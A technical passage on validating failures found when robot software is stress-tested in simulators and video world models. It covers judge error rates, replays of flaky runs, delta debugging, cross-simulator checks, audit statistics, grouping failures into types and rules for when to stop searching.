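Automatic checks of video quality don't reliably detect these errors. Ma and colleagues found that background consistency correlated negatively with human scores (−0.45), because a model that generates a still image has a perfectly consistent background. A general VLM's judgments of whether contact, force and friction looked realistic were also a poor guide (−0.11). The consistency of the main objects was a much better one (0.88), but these correlations compare whole video models, so they don't show whether a particular failure is real.

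A tester can let the judge answer "simulation error" as a third option, as in the previous section's labelling scheme. They can also regenerate the video several times from the same starting image and actions, using a different random seed each time. If the cup disappears in only one of five versions, the video model probably caused the error. If it disappears in all five, the robot may have dropped it, or the video model may be making the same mistake every time.

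### Looking for unsafe behaviour in a video simulator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to test a two-armed robot. The adapted model predicted the views of four cameras from a starting image and a series of robot poses. The robot's software used the generated images to choose its next movements, and the model then generated new images showing the predicted result.

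The researchers first checked whether the simulator could predict how often the robot would succeed. They tested eight versions of the robot's software on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated videos and on real robots. People watched the eight-second generated videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but the robot succeeded less often in the videos than in reality.

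This bias can add false alarms to a failure search. If a robot fails in 40% of the generated runs but only 20% of the corresponding real ones, at least half of the generated failures don't occur in the real runs. The simulator could still rank the versions correctly, so a good ranking doesn't show that individual failures are real.

The researchers then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distractions and backgrounds to the starting images. They also recreated the edited scenes with real objects and ran the robots in them. For one version of the software, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most failures, background changes fewer, and distracting objects the fewest. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but based on only a few kinds of change. People who watched the videos also saw a common cause of failure. When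 told to pick up an unfamiliar object, such as a pink brush, the robot often went for a familiar one, such as a banana.

To look for unsafe behaviour, the team generated pairs of an image and a request to the robot. A VLM critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only pairs that met three conditions. First, the scene had to contain a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a hot object. Second, working out what was safe had to require both the image and the request. Third, the situation had to be ambiguous. For example, the request might be to pick up "the bottle" when there were several and one was dangerous, or to put something on a counter where part of the surface was too close to a person.

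The critic also had to leave out requests that were plainly unsafe, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A separate filter could reject those without running the robot. The remaining scenes tested how the robot handled requests it could carry out either safely or unsafely.

The researchers found potentially unsafe behaviour in the simulator and reproduced examples of it on real robots, so at least some of the failures weren't errors of the video model. However, these examples can't establish what share of the simulated failures were real or how many unsafe behaviours the simulator missed. The study's more than 1,600 real trials provide much stronger evidence about success rates than about safety.

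The VLM chose the scenes here, which is less risky than having it judge the runs. A harmless scene that the critic keeps wastes a run, but the tester may never learn of a failure if a judge passes the run. The critic can still limit what the test finds by discarding a scene that would have revealed a failure. Unlike AST, the method also doesn't use the result of one run to choose the next.

### Using these judges in a search

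Few researchers have tested such judges inside a search that optimises against them. The evaluations of FAIL-Detect, Sentinel, FIDeL and VISOR all used runs that had not been selected to get a particular verdict. A search would select for the judge's errors, as the previous section showed for classifiers, so the judge's false alarm rate would probably be higher than in these evaluations.

The guarantee from conformal prediction doesn't prevent a search from finding false alarms. It applies to new runs that arise in the same way as the calibration runs, whereas a search chooses the disturbances deliberately. Even under ordinary conditions, a 5% false alarm rate allows about 100 false alarms in 2,000 successful runs, and a search needs to find only one of them.

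A search would find supposed failures even more easily with a strict VLM as the judge. GPT-4.1 labeled as failures three-quarters of the successful runs in which the robot moved one object near another. If its labels decided which runs belonged to the failure set E, a search on that task would usually report a failure within two runs, even if the robot had succeeded in both.

A tester can avoid some of this by keeping the judge out of the reward. They can search with the written criterion, save all the runs, and then use the anomaly detector or VLM to decide which runs people should watch first. The judge will still make mistakes, but the search won't have favored runs that exploit them. Based on VISOR's figures, judging 2,000 runs would cost about $60 and take about four hours of computing. Reviewers should start with the runs that passed the written criterion but that the judge flagged,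 since they are the most likely to reveal a kind of failure the criterion leaves out.

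## Checking the failures found and deciding when to stop

A flagged run may come from a fault in the robot, a mistake by the judge, a simulator artifact, or a disturbance that would never happen in practice. To tell these apart, the tester can replay the run, have people confirm the failure, test whether small changes remove it, recompute its likelihood, and repeat it in a better simulator or on hardware. The tester starts with the checks that need the least time and equipment, so that few runs need the more demanding ones.

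### Replaying and confirming the failure

The tester first runs the simulator again with the same seeds or disturbances. One replay is enough if the simulator is fully repeatable, but physics calculations, the scheduling of parallel programs and message delays within the robot's software can all change the outcome. Software testers call a test flaky if its result varies in this way. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failing test. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator were potentially flaky. Because these rates differ so much, testers should measure how often results vary in their own simulator by replaying a few dozen ordinary runs.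 *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also found significant variation in CARLA, and recommends looking for operating conditions under which the variation is tolerable.

A tester with a flaky simulator needs several replays and shouldn't expect all of them to fail. If a failure recurs in half of replays, three replays will all fail only one time in eight. Even if none of ten replays fails, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as 26%. The original failure may have come from the simulator's uncontrolled randomness, or from a timing fault in the robot's own software that would also affect the real robot. The tester should therefore mark a run that doesn't fail again as unexplained and keep its recording.

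People then watch the replay without seeing the judge's score. If they consider the behaviour acceptable, the judge raised a false alarm, and the tester can label the run acceptable and use it to retrain the judge. If they see something physically impossible, such as a bowl sinking through a table, the simulator needs repair. Experts' verdicts depend on their experience, so a second person should review a run before the tester discards it.

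### Finding out what the failure needs

Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test to find the parts that cause the failure. A program splits the disturbances into groups, then runs the test with each group alone and with each group left out. If a smaller set still causes the failure, the program continues with that set. Otherwise it tries again with smaller groups. It stops when removing any single disturbance would prevent the failure. For a robot, removing a disturbance usually means replacing it with its most likely value, such as a sensor error of zero.

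In the three-push example, where the robot tips over if the pushes total at least 3 newtons, the path (2.5, 1, 0.8) has one more push than it needs. The robot still falls if either the second or the third push is removed, but not if both are. The program returns whichever failing pair it tries first, so its answer isn't always the smallest or most likely one.

If the simulator is flaky, one run can't show whether a shortened test still fails. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) repeated the runs and compared the failures statistically. They tested an elevator control system that makes some random choices and a small rover in a simulator with uncontrolled timing. The shortened tests reproduced the original failure more often than the full tests. With their faster method, the median reproduction rate for the rover was 100%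 on two circuits and above 80% on the third. They suggest that a shorter run leaves less time for random differences to build up. Selection may also contribute, because the method keeps shortened tests that happened to fail when it tried them.

If the failure remains after the program has removed every disturbance, either the robot fails in ordinary conditions or the judge flags ordinary behaviour. If removing any one disturbance prevents the failure, the robot fails only when all the disturbances occur together, and such a failure is usually less urgent.

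The tester can also change all the disturbances slightly and check whether the failure remains. AST tends to return paths on the edge of the failure set, because paths further inside are less likely, so many of these changes will remove even a real failure. If each push in (1,1,1) changes by a random amount of up to 0.2 newtons in either direction, the robot still falls half of the time. In the earlier section on classifiers, the classifier wrongly flagged paths with every push within 0.05 newtons of 0.5. The same changes would remove that false alarm about 98% of the time. A failure that nearly always disappears may be a quirk of the judge or the simulator, but it may also be a real failure that occurs only in a narrow range of conditions.

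### Recomputing the likelihood

The tester should recompute the likelihood of the shortened path, since removing unnecessary disturbances makes a path more likely. It also helps to calculate the likelihood under a disturbance model that the search didn't use, such as one with correlated disturbances. If pushes are independent, three pushes of 1 newton each are about 20 times as likely as a single push of 3 newtons. If every pair of pushes has a correlation of 0.9, the three small pushes are about ten trillion times as likely.

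A much lower likelihood under the new model suggests that the search exploited a weakness in the original model. The robot can still fail in this way, but engineers can give the failure a lower priority if they trust the new model more. If the two models are equally plausible, engineers need more data on the disturbances before ranking the failure.

### Repeating the failure elsewhere

Many failures found in one simulator don't occur in another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which a car driven by lane-keeping software would leave its lane. They used three driving simulators and counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in the others. On average, 47% of the failures from a search in one simulator were valid. Merging the results of separate searches in two simulators raised this to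 65%, and running every road in two simulators during the search raised it to 70%.

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect. This is reasonable, but simulators can all leave out the same effect, such as tyre slip. A failure in only one simulator can also be real if only that simulator models its cause.

Hardware tests give the strongest evidence. In the tests by Parashar and colleagues described earlier, a predictor trained only in simulation missed most of the real failures of a robot arm and a small racing car, but it wrongly predicted failure in only 1 of the arm's 11 safe scenarios and none of the car's 9. In these small tests, failures in simulation were more reliable than passes.

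Real diners and sensors won't repeat a simulated path exactly, so the tester has to recreate the conditions that delta debugging identified, with a dummy in place of any person at risk. If the robot fails in one of every ten such trials, the tester needs 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A few trials without a failure therefore don't refute the simulated one. If the robot still hasn't failed after many trials, the simulator is probably wrong, unless the trials left out a condition that matters.

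### How many flags are real

Suppose that a tester draws a million runs at random and 100 of them are true failures. The judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are real, which is a precision of 0.94%. Reviewing all the flags at 30 seconds each would take 84 hours. For half of the flags to be real, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 good runs. A second judge with the same error rates would raise the precision to about 47% if it checked only the flagged runs and its errors were independent of the first judge's. Two models that watch the same video will probably share many errors, so the gain would be smaller.

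The 0.94% applies only to random runs. A search raises precision by finding more true failures than random simulation, but lowers it by also finding more runs that the judge wrongly labels as failures, as in the earlier classifier example. So neither the judge's accuracy on a test set nor its precision on random runs can predict how many of the search's results are real failures.

To measure precision, the share of flagged runs that are real failures, the tester needs people to review a random sample of the runs the search flagged. If they confirm 30 of 100, the estimated precision is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. This interval assumes that the runs are independent. If 60 of the 100 are slight variations of one path, the sample contains far less information, and the tester should group similar runs and sample from the groups instead. After retraining the judge,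 the tester needs a new sample, because the next search will find different mistakes in the judge.

### Auditing the runs that passed

Reviewers can find failures that the judge missed only if they also watch runs that it passed. If they watch 300 random passed runs and find no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed runs are failures. But an audit of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 reviews, or 250 hours at 30 seconds each.

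The 1% refers to the share of passed runs that are failures, not the share of failures that the judge misses. In the table above, 5 of the 989,906 passed runs are failures. If the judge missed every failure, 100 of about 990,000 passed runs would be failures. An audit of 300 passed runs would probably find no failures in either case, so it couldn't distinguish a judge that misses 5% of failures from one that misses them all.

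The judge can be tested directly on failures that people have already confirmed. If it misses 3 of 60, its estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. This test covers only known kinds of failure. To look for other kinds, reviewers can focus on runs the judge passed but where a miss is more likely, such as runs that scored just below its failure threshold or that a different judge flagged. They should also review some passed runs chosen at random, because the judge may give a very low score to a failure unlike any in its training data.

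### An audit in both directions

*RoboBugBench* audits the judge it uses to decide whether a software repair has fixed a robot's navigation. The judge drives the simulated robot through each mission three times and checks measurements such as collisions, speed and distance from the goal. Compared with independently assigned labels, it wrongly rejected 1 of 6 cases and wrongly accepted 2 of 8. Because these samples are tiny, the 95% intervals run from under 1% to 64% for false rejections and from 3% to 65% for false acceptances.

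The researchers then gave the judge 11 fake repairs, each of which hid a failure without fixing its cause. The judge accepted all 11. It also accepted 5 genuine repairs, so a test with only genuine repairs would have shown no errors.

Part of the problem was that the judge combined its measurements by checking whether each run fell within a permitted range. The researchers rescored the same runs with a statistical test of whether the measurements had the same distribution as those of a correctly repaired robot. At a strict significance level, the test rejected 4 of the 11 fakes and none of the 5 genuine repairs. At a looser level, it rejected 7 fakes but also 1 genuine repair.

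The remaining fakes produced measurements too similar to those of a real repair. In one case, the fake stored a new setting in a variable that the program never read, and the robot moved as it did with the real repair. If two systems produce identical measurements, no rule applied to those measurements can distinguish them. Similarly, a judge that receives only the restaurant robot's position and speed can't detect spilt soup. The tester has to record something else, such as the liquid level in the bowl, because a stricter threshold won't help.

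Requiring a repair to pass all three runs caused the opposite error, rejecting correct repairs. A correct repair with a 90% chance of passing each run passes all three only 73% of the time.

The researchers also found checks that couldn't detect anything. An early version of the judge accepted a repair that left the robot standing still, since a stationary robot doesn't collide. Later, a broken connection made every measurement zero for about a day, but two tests of the system still passed. A tester can catch such faults by giving the judge a few known failures and known good runs before each batch and confirming that its verdicts on the two groups differ.

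### Grouping failures into types

A hundred confirmed failures may have only three causes, so the tester has to group them. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automated this for recordings of failures. Their program starts from the image at the moment of failure and works backwards and forwards in time, keeping an image only if it differs enough from the last one kept. A vision-language model then describes the probable cause. A language model sorts these descriptions into types several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list. It then assigns each recording to one or more types and marks those that fit none.

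The researchers tested the method on RoboFail, a dataset of failures in kitchen tasks for which experts had defined eight types. The merged list covered all eight, and its precision, which measures how closely each discovered type matches an expert one, was 0.92. The program's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for assigning recordings to types was 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for directly comparing the text of the descriptions. However, the language model that created the types also scored how well they matched the experts' list, so human scores would be stronger evidence.

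The individual explanations were less reliable. By a language model's scoring, 76% of them agreed with the experts' explanations for simulated failures, but only 57% did for real ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the VLM can give plausible but wrong causes. In a simulator, the tester can check a proposed cause by removing it and replaying the run. If the VLM gives a chair as the cause of a spill, but the robot still spills the soup with the chair gone, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

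The failure types also helped improve a robot. When the researchers retrained an indoor navigation robot with extra data from places that matched its failure types, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data from evenly spread places reduced it only to 34%.

There is no single correct list of failure types, and the number of types can depend on the grouping method. Valle and colleagues found that one common clustering method produced three groups and another produced one for the same set of rover failures, whose positions varied by only about 5 centimetres. A tester can group failures that need the same repair, even if they happen in different places.

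The tester then writes each type as a criterion for the next search. For spills, this might be a limit on sideways acceleration while the robot carries soup. Before using the criterion, the tester checks that it flags the confirmed spills and passes normal deliveries. The tester can then run one search for the most likely spill and another that leaves all known types out of the failure set E to find new ones. If nobody can write a rule for a type, the tester can instead use a classifier trained on examples of that type.

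Testers can also search the conditions around a known failure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, rebuilt real failures of a robot arm in simulation, then varied the conditions that seemed relevant and held the others fixed. They used these scenes to retrain the robot, but a tester could use them to find the range of conditions under which a failure occurs. If the diagnosis of the failure is wrong, the search will vary the wrong conditions.

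### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. This is easy to plan and hard to manipulate, but it guarantees nothing about the failures that remain. It can also waste effort, because some searches can stop finding new failures within hours while others still find them after days.

A second rule is to stop when recent batches contain no new types of failure. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, connects this to a problem in ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't seen yet. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n random draws, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw reveals a new type is

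$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If three types of failure each occurred once in 10,000 random runs, the chance that the next run fails in a new way is about 0.03%.

This estimate can be badly wrong in small samples, and *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a stopping rule based on it alone may stop too early. Suppose that 20 confirmed failures consist of four types with five examples each. The estimate is zero, but a fifth type that accounts for 5% of failures would have a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 20.

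*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$U \le \frac{f_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With the same 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 5.1%, far above the estimate of 0.03%. Even if no type appeared exactly once, lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 2.6 billion runs. The limit assumes that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. If the tester instead checks up to 20 times and stops at the first good result, they have to replace ln(4/δ) with ln(80/δ), which raises the limit to 6.6%.

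Both formulas assume random draws, whereas a search uses earlier results to choose later runs. Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well for a program that searches for software bugs by favouring inputs that reach new code. AST is probably a harder case because it concentrates on variations of one path. It may find the same type of failure hundreds of times, which would bring the estimate close to zero while other types remain undiscovered. The tester should therefore use the random runs in each batch for the estimate. The estimate also depends on how failures are grouped, since broader types leave fewer new ones to find.

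The third rule is to stop when the upper limit on the failure probability is low enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a Bayesian version, which starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n independent runs with n_f failures, the average of the updated distribution is

$$\frac{n_f+1}{n+2}.$$

After 1,000 random runs without a failure, the estimated failure probability is about 0.1%, and there is a 95% probability that the true value is below 0.3%. The calculation assumes that the failure probability stays constant, so the tester has to restart the count whenever the software changes. It also counts only failures that the judge recognises, so if the judge can't detect spills, a million runs without a flag put no upper limit on how often the robot spills soup.

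People reviewing random runs can catch a wider range of failures, including kinds nobody had named in advance. The tester can set the budget first and reserve part of it for these reviews. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 reviews take 25 hours. If reviewers find no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains a failure they would recognise. The claim applies only to the tested software version and the simulator's model of disturbances, and it doesn't cover failures the simulator can't produce.
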